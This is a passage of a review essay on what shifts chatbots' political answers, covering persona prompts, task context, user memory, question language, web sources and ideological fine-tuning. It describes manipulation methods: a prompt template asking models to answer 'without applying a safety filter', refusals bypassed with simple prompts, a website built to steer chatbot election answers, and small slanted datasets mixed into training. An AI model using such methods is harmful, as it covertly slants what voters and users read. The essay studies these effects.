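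Three of the four small models moved to the economic right under the left-libertarian label. Qwen2.5 7B moved further right under this label than under the right-authoritarian one. Random sensitivity to wording can't explain that, because rephrasing the prompt moved this model's average economic score by only about 0.2 points. Mistral's shift of 0.68 is less certain, since rephrasing moved its average by about 0.4.

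The study does not establish why this happened. One guess is that the small models reacted to the word "libertarian", which in American politics usually goes with free markets, and gave too little weight to "left leaning". This fits with the fact that all three moved in the libertarian direction on the social scale. Running the experiment with "left leaning" alone would be an easy test. Whatever the cause, an operator can't assume that a small model will move in the direction the label names.

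### Longer descriptions, reminders and templates

Debevc and colleagues used fewer personas but varied their wording more. They wrote five, one for each quadrant of the compass and one centrist. Each persona had short versions that only named the ideology and longer ones that explained its principles. The longer versions generally pushed the larger models further towards the economic extremes. They made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion weights, perhaps because those models could not connect a detailed description with each new proposition.

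A persona instruction can change a capable model's score a lot. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the 20-point economic scale by default, +6.94 when speaking as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 when speaking as a Marxist, a range of more than 14 points.

The authoritarian-left persona was the hardest to produce. Excluding the smallest model, which answered nearly at random, the models averaged 74% left-leaning answers on economic questions, as the persona required. On social questions, they averaged only 48% authoritarian answers, when chance would give 50%. The models almost never refused. In this role, Gemma 3 27B rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime. The researchers could not tell whether the training data, safety training or the way the quiz defined authoritarianism was responsible.

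Under the centrist persona, Gemma 3 27B mostly gave its usual economic answers in a milder form. The share of those answers that used "strongly" fell from 61% to 21%, but the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%.

Reminding a model that it was taking a political test moved most runs slightly towards the centre. For some combinations of model and persona, particularly those with the authoritarian-right persona, it had little effect or the opposite effect. Debevc and colleagues put this down to how the reminder framed the task rather than to the models becoming more neutral.

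Another template told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, the template moved the social score towards the authoritarian end in all 12 set-ups tested, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points. The match between answers and the assigned persona clearly improved in 18 of 48 comparisons, clearly worsened in 15 and showed no clear change in the other 15. The shift on the compass alone therefore does not show that the template made models better at playing authoritarian personas.

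The answers to individual propositions suggest why. Even with no persona, the template made models more willing to agree that their race has superior qualities, that one-party states have an advantage and that astrology explains many things, which looks like acquiescence again. Playing a persona well means agreeing with some propositions and disagreeing with others, so a general push towards agreement moves some personas closer to their targets and others further away. A shift in coordinates therefore does not prove that a model is following its persona better.

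### Beyond questionnaires

Personas also affect what models write. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had five models comment on short news items that contained evidence for both sides. The system prompt assigned each model one of three American voter types, from the left, the centre and the right. Three other models scored the commentaries from −10 to +10. The persona explained roughly 11% to 25% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. Differences between the news items explained well over half, so the subject mattered more than the persona.

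A persona can also affect decisions about other people's speech. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) first ran the compass experiment on six models and picked 400 personas per model from the edges of the map. They then had each model adopt each of its personas and judge whether the same texts or memes were hateful. Extreme personas are the most likely to show an effect, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to the effect of an ordinary persona.

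Overall accuracy hardly changed in the three text-only models. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 80.8% without a persona to 81.3% with one. To find out whether the personas were making the same decisions, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two personas each flag half of the posts at random, they agree about 50% of the time, and κ is 0. If they instead agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.5. The table compares pairs of personas from the same quadrant of the compass with pairs from different quadrants. The general texts concern groups such as women, Muslims and white people. The political posts are Reddit comments that abuse groups such as liberals and conservatives.

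| Model | General texts: same quadrant | General texts: different quadrants | Political posts: same quadrant | Political posts: different quadrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.654 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.639 | 0.517 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.583 | 0.414 |

Ideology made little difference to agreement on general texts but a much larger difference on political posts, and the gap was widest in the largest model.

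More worryingly, with Llama 3.1 70B, personas on each side caught more of the abuse aimed at their own people than the other side's personas did. Left-wing personas flagged 61% of the posts attacking left-wingers, while right-wing personas flagged 41%. For posts attacking right-wingers, the figures were 63% and 76%. With the small Llama, left-wing personas flagged more than right-wing ones whichever group was attacked.

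The dataset's annotators labelled all of these political posts as hateful, so every post a persona failed to flag counts as a mistake. The test can't show whether the personas would also have flagged harmless criticism of their own side.

Debevc and colleagues found only modest persona effects on hate-speech detection, but the two studies do not really conflict. They used general texts, for which Civelli and colleagues also found small effects. They also measured persona effects across all targeted groups combined, so increases for one group could have cancelled out decreases for another. A company that checks only its moderation system's overall accuracy could miss a partisan persona for the same reason.

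### Is it only imitation?

An obvious objection to all these results is that the model was following instructions. Answering as a conservative shows that it can reproduce views that conservatives tend to hold, just as an actor can play a fascist convincingly without becoming one. On this view, the compass experiments measure a skill, and the model's own disposition, if it has one, does not change.

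Several findings suggest that the range of political positions a model takes across personas reflects how well it can portray other people, rather than how easily it loses its own politics. Larger models had wider ranges, which makes sense if they are better at portrayal. As a check, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* compared a prompt that told the model "You are" the persona with one that asked which position the persona would most likely take. The second prompt asks for a prediction, so the answer wouldn't count as the model's own opinion. Average scores differed between the two prompts, but the models' ranges relative to one another stayed largely the same. Speaking as someone and predicting what they would say may therefore be nearly the same task for a model.

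There is also some evidence from inside the models that playing a role changes what they say far more than what they internally represent as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. They then prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model stayed in character on every question about its identity, but the probe scored false claims that the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, much like other false claims.

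The probe may detect how plausible a statement is rather than anything like belief. The claims were also factual, and nobody can train a truth probe on whether the rich pay too much tax. The result therefore applies most directly to political questions with factual answers, such as which side commits more violence, and only by analogy to questions of value.

The reply to the objection is that whether the model is acting doesn't matter to anyone who receives the output. If a moderation system lets an abusive post through because of a right-wing persona, the post's target sees the same post either way. A reader of slanted commentary may not know that the system prompt contains a persona. This seems right about effects. It also fits the definition of a political disposition, since a persona is one of the stated conditions. But a persona does not change the default disposition.

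However, the reply assumes that acting and conviction produce the same output, which may be true only of a first answer, before anyone objects. Sturgeon and colleagues also had models assert one of their character's false beliefs and then challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models fine-tuned on 300 examples of a character's answers stood by the belief only 14% of the time, and prompted models did so even less often. Models given a more intensive form of character training stood by it 62% of the time.

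In the political commentaries, Fu and colleagues likewise found that the assigned persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's stated identity or opinions moved the answer. A conservative persona moved the model's starting point to the right but made it hardly any more resistant to the user's influence, whereas one would expect a committed conservative to be harder than most people to talk into a progressive position.

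## Tasks, users, languages and web sources that move answers without a political instruction

A persona instruction can be expected to change a chatbot's politics because it asks for a different speaker. But political answers can also change when nobody has asked for a different speaker or a particular slant. The answer may depend on whether the user wants a Reddit post or a news article, what job they mentioned weeks ago, or whether they are writing in Chinese. If the model searches the web, its answer may also change when it finds a party's own newspaper.

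### The task

The *deployment context* of a model's choice is the job it is doing when it chooses, such as writing a news article. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested how much this context matters by giving five models pairs of options in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a video blog, and a neutral version with no task. A line above the question announced the task, and a line below the options told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens (words or fragments of words) before choosing A or B. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and together they made more than 1.2 million choices.

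In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, were more factual. Each country's wins and losses determined its rank for each trait in each context. For 76.7% of the country–trait pairs (e.g. Nigeria and interesting culture), the rank differed significantly between at least two contexts.

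That figure overstates how often any two contexts differ, because five contexts make ten pairs and one significant difference among them is enough to count. When the researchers compared two contexts at a time with a stricter test, 37% of the comparisons were significant. Incidental changes produced far fewer significant differences. On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task gave a significant result in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

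Compared with its own average, every model ranked countries of the Global South higher when it wrote a video script, and countries of the Global North higher when it had no task. An earlier audit of GPT-4o mini had concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North. Its questions were asked without a task, a condition in which all five of these models were towards the end of their range that most favoured the North. Some of the bias it found may therefore come from asking without a task.

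The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in different regions, sums of money, animals saved and events that affect the AI itself. From the models' choices, the researchers estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model picks it, with "no change" fixed at zero. The exchange rate between two outcomes is the ratio of their utilities:

exchange rate = utility of A ÷ utility of B

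Suppose a model has a utility of 3 for saving a life and 2 for receiving a million dollars when it writes a news article. The life is then worth 1.5 times as much as the money. If the same model's utilities are 3.7 and 1 when it writes a Reddit post, the life is worth 3.7 times as much. Saving the life has the higher utility in both cases, but the exchange rate is almost two and a half times as high in the Reddit post.

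The real results were similar. The order of the outcomes stayed broadly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 means an identical order. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude's rates varied most (by a factor of 3.68) and those of the smallest Llama varied least (1.69). The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of about 1.9. For one pair in ten the factor was above 20, but such extremes deserve little weight, because a ratio becomes very large when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

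Most changes in rank were small, but some were uncomfortable. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in each of six world regions, out of seven. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

None of these questions concerned parties or policies, so the study doesn't directly measure left or right leanings. Forced choices may also exaggerate what a reader would notice, since a model must choose one option even when its preference is very slight. When nine models wrote free text instead, the emotion and personality scores of their texts differed from the baseline by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. The closest political parallel is GPT, whose Swedish election texts were much more balanced than its thirty-word answers.

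### The user

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. Some versions of the questions added a remark such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". All the models were sensitive to these remarks to some degree, Gemini models most, then Claude, then GPT. The remarks had most effect on questions about the candidates, campaign events and the significance of the election. These findings are now historical, since the models date from GPT-4o's generation or earlier. They also don't establish that answers moved towards the user's side, because an answer can change in other ways.

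The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) measures how far ChatGPT's answers move towards the user's politics. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races sent the same kinds of election question from their own accounts. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on, so that it could draw on their earlier conversations, and twice with it off. The researchers knew each participant's party but never told ChatGPT. Two judge models, which weren't shown the memory setting, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

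Participants asked every question twice so that the researchers could separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation in ChatGPT's answers. After subtracting that variation, the remaining difference in slant was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party.

These effects are small and the results are preliminary, but individual answers sometimes differed much more. When a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked with memory off, the judges rated ChatGPT's answer 0. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges rated the answer −3. One pair of answers could differ that much by chance, and the judges found only two outright recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice. More often, the slant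 seemed to come from what an answer emphasised, while tone and sources stayed about the same. The comparison may understate how much depends on who is asking, because models often have access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

Not all of this is clearly bias. Somebody who has talked to ChatGPT for months about medical bills may want an answer that focuses on healthcare, and that focus may favour one party's candidate. But the user still gets a more partisan answer without asking for one, and probably can't tell.

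### The language

Debevc and colleagues found that the language of the question changes small models' scores on the Political Compass. *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか* (Furuta, 2026), a study from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, suggests that language also matters for larger models and real disputes. In August 2026, Furuta asked nine models 15 yes-or-no questions about disputes between China and Japan, ten times each in Japanese, English and Chinese. Each question had a matching statement from the Chinese government or its media, and an answer counted as pro-Chinese if it agreed with that statement.

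The pro-Chinese share of answers was 16.8% in Japanese, 21.6% in English and 33.8% in Chinese. Two Chinese models, Kimi and DeepSeek, were above 60% in Chinese and account for much of the 33.8%. If every model gave about the same number of answers, the other seven averaged at most about 26%. The measure records only whose account an answer matched, not whether the answer was right.

The models' sources also changed with the language. Asked in English whether the Takaichi government's view of history signals a revival of militarism, the models answered "yes" 62.2% of the time. Chinese state media such as Xinhua and the People's Daily were among the sources they cited most, while only 2.2% of the answers cited a Japanese government website. The language of a question may therefore affect the answers partly through the pages a model finds and partly through what it learned from text in that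 language, but these percentages can't separate the two effects.

### Web sources

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, looked more closely at sources during Japan's general election of February 2026. They sent five models with web search 36,300 requests from invented voters asking which of 11 parties to choose. Each voter had a gender, a region and an urban or rural home, and nearly all had an opinion on one of 12 issues. Stated opinions moved recommendation rates by 50 to 98 percentage points, and demographic details moved them by 0.5 to 7. Voting advice is meant to follow the voter's opinions, so a large effect does not by itself show bias.

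When a voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance that a model recommended the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, even though two other left-wing parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held the same position. A general left-wing lean can't explain this, because when voters gave no opinion, four of the five models recommended the Communists less than 2% of the time, and three most often chose the conservative Liberal Democratic Party.

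Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to which pages the models can reach. Major Japanese news outlets block the programs that AI companies use to collect pages, while the Communist Party leaves its whole website open to them, including its newspaper, *Akahata*, which looks like any other news site. The party's site was among the five sites cited most by each of the four models that regularly gave links.

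This is plausible but probably incomplete. GPT-5 Mini depended most on party websites, which were the main source for 42% of its answers. Yet the pull towards the Communists was strongest in the two versions of Grok, which relied mostly on national newspapers. Those versions also allow a cleaner test, because they used the same model and differed only in whether they searched X as well as the web. Adding X changed no party's share by more than two points, and the left gained slightly overall.

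In the American midterms, the choice of sources seemed to matter much more. On 21 October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The prompt told the models to give one name and not to hedge. Both could search the web, and each answered every question three times. This table is based on counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026).

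| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |

When they named a candidate from one of the two main parties, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. Both models often refused, so these choices made up 75% of all GPT's answers and 66% of Grok's. If refusals and other candidates count as neutral, GPT's lean score is −0.73 and Grok's is +0.60, on the scale from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right).

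*Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that GPT and Grok agreed in fewer than one race in ten. GPT mostly picked Democrats and Grok mostly picked Republicans, even where the other party was dominant. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

GPT and Grok also used different sources. Grok's search results included a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23% and X in 41%, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT was more likely to look up positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes searched only for the Democrat. Grok usually searched for both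 candidates, and was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican was caught up in a scandal.

Parikh later turned search off for a sample of 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three races. When Parikh repeated this for all 479 races, Grok refused on all three attempts in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Parikh interprets this to mean that GPT's choices are mostly set in its weights already, while Grok's depend on what it searches for and finds.

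The claim about GPT seems sound, because it still leaned the same way without any web pages. The claim about Grok is less certain. As 林 notes, these runs changed both the information about the candidates and the access to search. A refusal also doesn't reveal whom the model would have picked. Something also led Grok to search for crime and immigration before it had read any pages. Parikh suspects that both models were looking for reasons to justify leans they already had, which would make the conservative sources partly a result of Grok's lean rather than only its cause.

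Hidden instructions could also be responsible. Requests to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens that Convovo had not written and could neither read nor remove. Begeek mentions this for only some requests, but 林 and Bot Mutiny report it for every one. The extra text might be a harmless description of the search tool, or it might contain instructions about which sources to trust. If it contains such instructions, Grok's picks would be another effect of a system prompt and much weaker evidence about the web.

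OpenAI objected that the study used a developer API with a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT is objective by design. The ChatGPT and Grok apps did refuse the same question, although Parikh later got past the refusals with simple prompts and received largely similar recommendations. OpenAI has a point about ordinary use, since ChatGPT also hardly ever endorsed a candidate in the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit. But a refusal in the app doesn't show that the underlying model has no political lean, and other companies build products on the API.

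Models can cite quite different sources when the question is more open-ended. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models one simple, open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races, every day for the 18 days before the midterms. Grok cited the New York Times more than any other news outlet. Convovo's demand for a single name probably helped to bring up voter guides, which recommend candidates. Most pairs of models shared under a tenth of their sources, even when given the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to candidates' own sites, while more than half of Claude's were to news.

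Because chatbots rely on the web, outsiders can influence their answers without changing the prompt or the weights. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, a site one man built with AI to influence what chatbots tell voters. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used established guides from nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

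A website can clearly change a chatbot's answer, though a citation doesn't prove that it did. Furuta reports that a BBC journalist published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology reporters on his own website, and within 24 hours ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating it as fact. Answers about an obscure local race may be nearly as easy to manipulate. The operator can't undo this kind of shift by deleting a line from the prompt, and would have to block the site or switch search off.

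### Harder to explain than obedience

A model that turns conservative on command can be explained as having a single fixed disposition that it sets aside to follow the order. The school essay is harder to explain this way, because nobody asked Claude to weigh lives differently in an essay. If its answers came from one stable ranking, the essay should have reflected the same ranking. The answer to the bare question is not obviously the true one either. Trhlik and colleagues found that the neutral condition was often an outlier among the five contexts, not in the middle as one might expect.

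One reply is that the task itself contains an instruction. A Reddit post has to be something that Reddit users might write, and a video script has to be written in the first person as the user. The model may therefore be playing an unnamed persona while its own ranking stays the same. Trhlik and colleagues concede that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers the user expects. A follow-up could add a line to every task asking for the model's own judgement, regardless of what the intended readers would think. If the shifts then disappeared, that would support the reply.

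However, if a Reddit post implies a persona, the bare question may imply one too, since the model answers it in formal, heavily hedged prose much like a school essay. It would then be hard to name any condition in which the model's answers reflect its own politics.

Shifts from web pages count less against the idea that a chatbot has a fixed disposition. A person with settled values can recommend a different candidate after reading a different newspaper, because the recommendation depends on both values and beliefs about the candidates. If anything, Convovo's results suggest some stable difference between GPT and Grok, at least as each was set up, because they chose different topics to look up before reading anything.

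The task effects aren't random either, since all five models moved the same way when they wrote a video script. One could therefore describe each model as having a fixed rule that gives different answers in different contexts, much as a person can be reliably blunt with friends but tactful at work. I think this is the most defensible way to say a chatbot has a fixed disposition, but it is a much weaker claim than people usually make when they call a chatbot left-wing or right-wing. A test in one context reveals only part of such a rule.

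## Fine-tuning on political text

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas a system prompt, a task or a web page changes what the model reads. A model trained on slanted examples may therefore lean differently even in a fresh conversation with no political instructions.

### How the training works

In the simplest method, the model learns to imitate. Each example pairs a question with a reply that the developer wants. The model reads the question and gives a probability to each word of the reply. The training software turns these probabilities into a loss, which is high when the reply was improbable:

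loss = −log P(w₁ | question) − log P(w₂ | question, w₁) − log P(w₃ | question, w₁, w₂) − …

For each weight, the software then calculates which direction of change would reduce the loss and moves the weight slightly that way. After training on thousands of replies that argue for lower taxes, the model is more likely to make such arguments when asked about tax. It uses the same weights to answer questions about guns and schools, so those answers can change too.

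Preference training uses two replies to each question, one preferred and one rejected. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the most common version, direct preference optimisation or DPO. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

score(reply) = β × log [P_new(reply) ÷ P_original(reply)]

loss = −log σ(score(preferred) − score(rejected))

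β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the original, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The two models are identical at the start, so both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred reply ten times as probable as before and the rejected one a tenth as probable. The scores become +0.23 and −0.23, and the loss falls to 0.49.

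The loss depends on the difference between the two scores, so training mostly teaches the model whatever distinguishes the replies. When the replies argue for opposite policies at the same length and in the same tone, the model mainly learns the politics. It also learns to write more angrily if the preferred reply is the angrier one.

Either method could adjust all of a model's billions of weights, but this takes a lot of expensive memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of the cost. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and trains two much thinner ones, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

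W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α sets the size of the addition. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% of that. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion weights on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as the card in a good gaming PC has. They rounded the frozen weights to save memory.

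An operator can restore the old probabilities by deleting a system prompt. Fine-tuning leaves no text to delete, and an auditor who reads the prompt will find nothing political in it. With LoRA, anyone who has kept the adapter (the thin matrices) separate can easily undo the change by detaching it, but someone who downloads a model with the adapter already merged into its weights can't.

### Left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5

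The first political fine-tunes used a lot of text. Rozado made three versions of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

| Model | Published sources | Snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | Magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*; books by writers such as Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | Magazines such as *National Review* and *The American Conservative*; books by writers such as Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
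| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank; a book by Steve McIntosh | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

GPT-3.5 wrote additional answers from each viewpoint for the training sets. After two passes through the data, LeftWingGPT moved left on the political quizzes and RightWingGPT moved right. DepolarizingGPT, which Rozado designed to integrate both perspectives, was nearer the centre on average.

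Fine-tuning on neutral text can also change quiz scores, so these results need a neutral comparison. Kamal and colleagues trained four small models on four kinds of task, such as summarisation, using one political and one neutral dataset for each. The neutral data significantly changed the social score in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and the economic score in 11. The political data significantly changed them in 13 and 11, respectively.

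However, Kamal and colleagues chose their political datasets for subject matter, not for a consistent slant, and they counted how often scores moved rather than whether they moved left or right. A side effect common to all fine-tuning could account for some of the distance that Rozado's models moved, but it can't easily explain why the left-wing and right-wing versions moved in opposite directions.

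### How little text is enough

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, tested much smaller amounts of text, and whether training on one topic affects others. They worked in four steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote about 6,000 questions on six topics, starting from real survey questions.
2. GPT-4 answered each question twice in under 100 words, once from the left and once from the right, without naming either side.
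3. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B or GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic. They first removed any questions that also touched on another of the six topics.
4. The new model answered questions on all six topics, and GPT-4 labelled each answer left, neutral or right.

The table shows lean scores after training on right-leaning answers about crime and guns. The scores run from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right) and are calculated from the published shares of each label.

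| Topic of the test questions | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | +0.86 | −0.11 | +0.92 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.66 | +0.27 | −0.78 | +0.80 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | −0.35 | −0.85 | +0.34 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.29 | +0.71 |
| Race | −0.83 | −0.02 | −0.82 | +0.63 |
| Science | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.52 | +0.50 |

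GPT-3.5 moved right by at least 1.0 on every topic, although it was fine-tuned only on answers about guns and crime. Llama's shift varied more by topic. Llama lost most or all of its left lean on race and about half of it on gender, but hardly moved on immigration and science, where it had started near zero. The economy was the only topic on which it went from a clear left lean to a right lean.

A plausible explanation for the spread is that people who write conservative things about guns tend to write conservative things about taxes too, and the model learned this association in pre-training. Fine-tuning that makes one kind of text more probable would then make the other more probable. Researchers have since looked for the neurons involved.

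The test prompt asked for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", so the scores show which side a model takes when it has to take one, not how partisan its ordinary answers would be. On race, gender and science, a thousand right-leaning training examples were also less partisan overall than a thousand left-leaning ones. When GPT-4 labelled the training answers it had written, it classed at least 97% of the left-leaning ones as left on every topic except science. It classed only 53% of the right-leaning ones on race as right, 43% on gender and 35% on science, and called most of the others neutral.

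Chen and colleagues tested how much data it takes to shift a model's politics. They trained Llama-2-7B on 100, 500 or about 1,000 answers about gender and sexuality, then tested it on the economy, race and immigration. A hundred left-leaning answers moved the scores on the economy and race close to −1, and the score on immigration from about zero to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning answers clearly moved the scores on the economy and race to the right but had almost no effect on the immigration score, which moved only slowly as the researchers added more answers. The popular summary that 100 examples are enough is true for five of the six combinations of topic and direction.

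The researchers also mixed 1,000 slanted answers into 52,000 ordinary training examples, so about 2% of the data was slanted, and the model still shifted substantially. This is worrying for developers who buy or collect training data in bulk, since a reviewer who reads a random sample of 50 examples would expect to see only about one slanted answer. The test doesn't show that 2% of a small dataset would be enough, because the number of slanted examples may matter more than their share.

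GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are several generations old, but similar effects have appeared in a later model. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning questions and answers about economics. The model's answers then shifted on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Fine-tuning shifted the model further than few-shot prompting, which places the same examples in the prompt. Data that isn't openly political produced similar shifts.

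Ordinary training data also provides some evidence. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances in the training data of three model families with the stances the models expressed, and found a correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation alone can't show that the data caused the models' stances, but the fine-tuning experiments make a causal link more credible.

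### Changed positions or a changed style?

GPT-4 wrote Chen and colleagues' training answers and judged the results, so a fine-tuned model might have picked up phrases that GPT-4 labels as conservative without taking more conservative positions. Chen and colleagues raised this possibility and ran several checks.

Three human annotators agreed fairly well with GPT-4's labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.70 to 0.73), but they checked answers from the original dataset, which GPT-4 had written, not answers from the fine-tuned models. Their agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognise slant in its own writing. It provides little evidence about whether the fine-tuned models had changed their positions or only their phrasing.

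The Political Compass is a better check, because its scores depend on whether a model agrees with human-written propositions. Whatever the training topic, models trained on left-leaning answers moved towards the libertarian left and those trained on right-leaning answers moved towards the authoritarian right, which style can't easily explain.

Chen and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judge answers to the same propositions. The six right-leaning versions of GPT-3.5 shifted by +0.63 to +0.89 on the lean score, while those of Llama shifted by only +0.03 to +0.34. The Llama version trained on race shifted least, but it had shifted by an average of +0.59 on the five topics outside its training data when GPT-4 judged its answers to the researchers' own questions.

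Some of this gap may come from stylistic cues that GPT-4 counted and Claude didn't. Some may also come from the questions, since the compass covers different subjects and Llama was hard to move to the right on topics where it started near the centre. GPT-3.5's positions almost certainly changed. Llama's changed too, but how far they moved right is much less certain.

Newer studies reduce the problem by taking the target positions from people. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) selects the 500 training questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most in surveys, and tests the models on 160 others. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the software rewards the good ones. The main reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the answer of a real person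 or party and 0 otherwise, so a model can't earn it just by sounding conservative.

### Learning from pairs of replies

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) applied preference training to politics in *PoliTune*. They took right-leaning posts from Truth Social and left-leaning ones from Reddit, and had a large Llama 3 model discard those with no useful political content. For each remaining post, the model wrote a question that the post could answer. It then wrote a reply that fitted the target ideology and an opposing reply of similar length. This produced 2,800 right-leaning pairs and 2,300 left-leaning ones.

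One question was how the model makes sure its sources are credible. In the right-leaning set, the preferred reply recommended the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected reply recommended the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC. Training on such pairs changes which sources a model treats as credible as well as the positions it takes on policy, which could affect its answers on many subjects.

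Agiza and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the models shifted in the intended political directions, as measured by the Political Compass and GPT-4's ratings. Models trained to imitate social media posts directly also shifted, but their writing was worse. For example, a left-leaning version of Mistral called itself a libertarian when asked about its ideology, and ended its answer with the stray words "can't afford it." The version of Llama trained on preference pairs wrote full, organised arguments.

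Preference training may not explain the better writing, because the two groups of models also learned from different text. One imitated social media posts, while the other learned from replies that a large model had written. Imitating only the preferred replies might have worked just as well. The ratings are also narrow, because GPT-4 scored answers to only four prompts, all of which asked directly about the model's ideology, a party or a politician.

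### Five positions instead of two

Left and right are crude categories, so Paschalides and colleagues tried to train models to express five positions in American politics: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. For example, a progressive-left answer might call for an immediate ban on fossil fuels, while a left-wing one would call for phasing them out over a decade.

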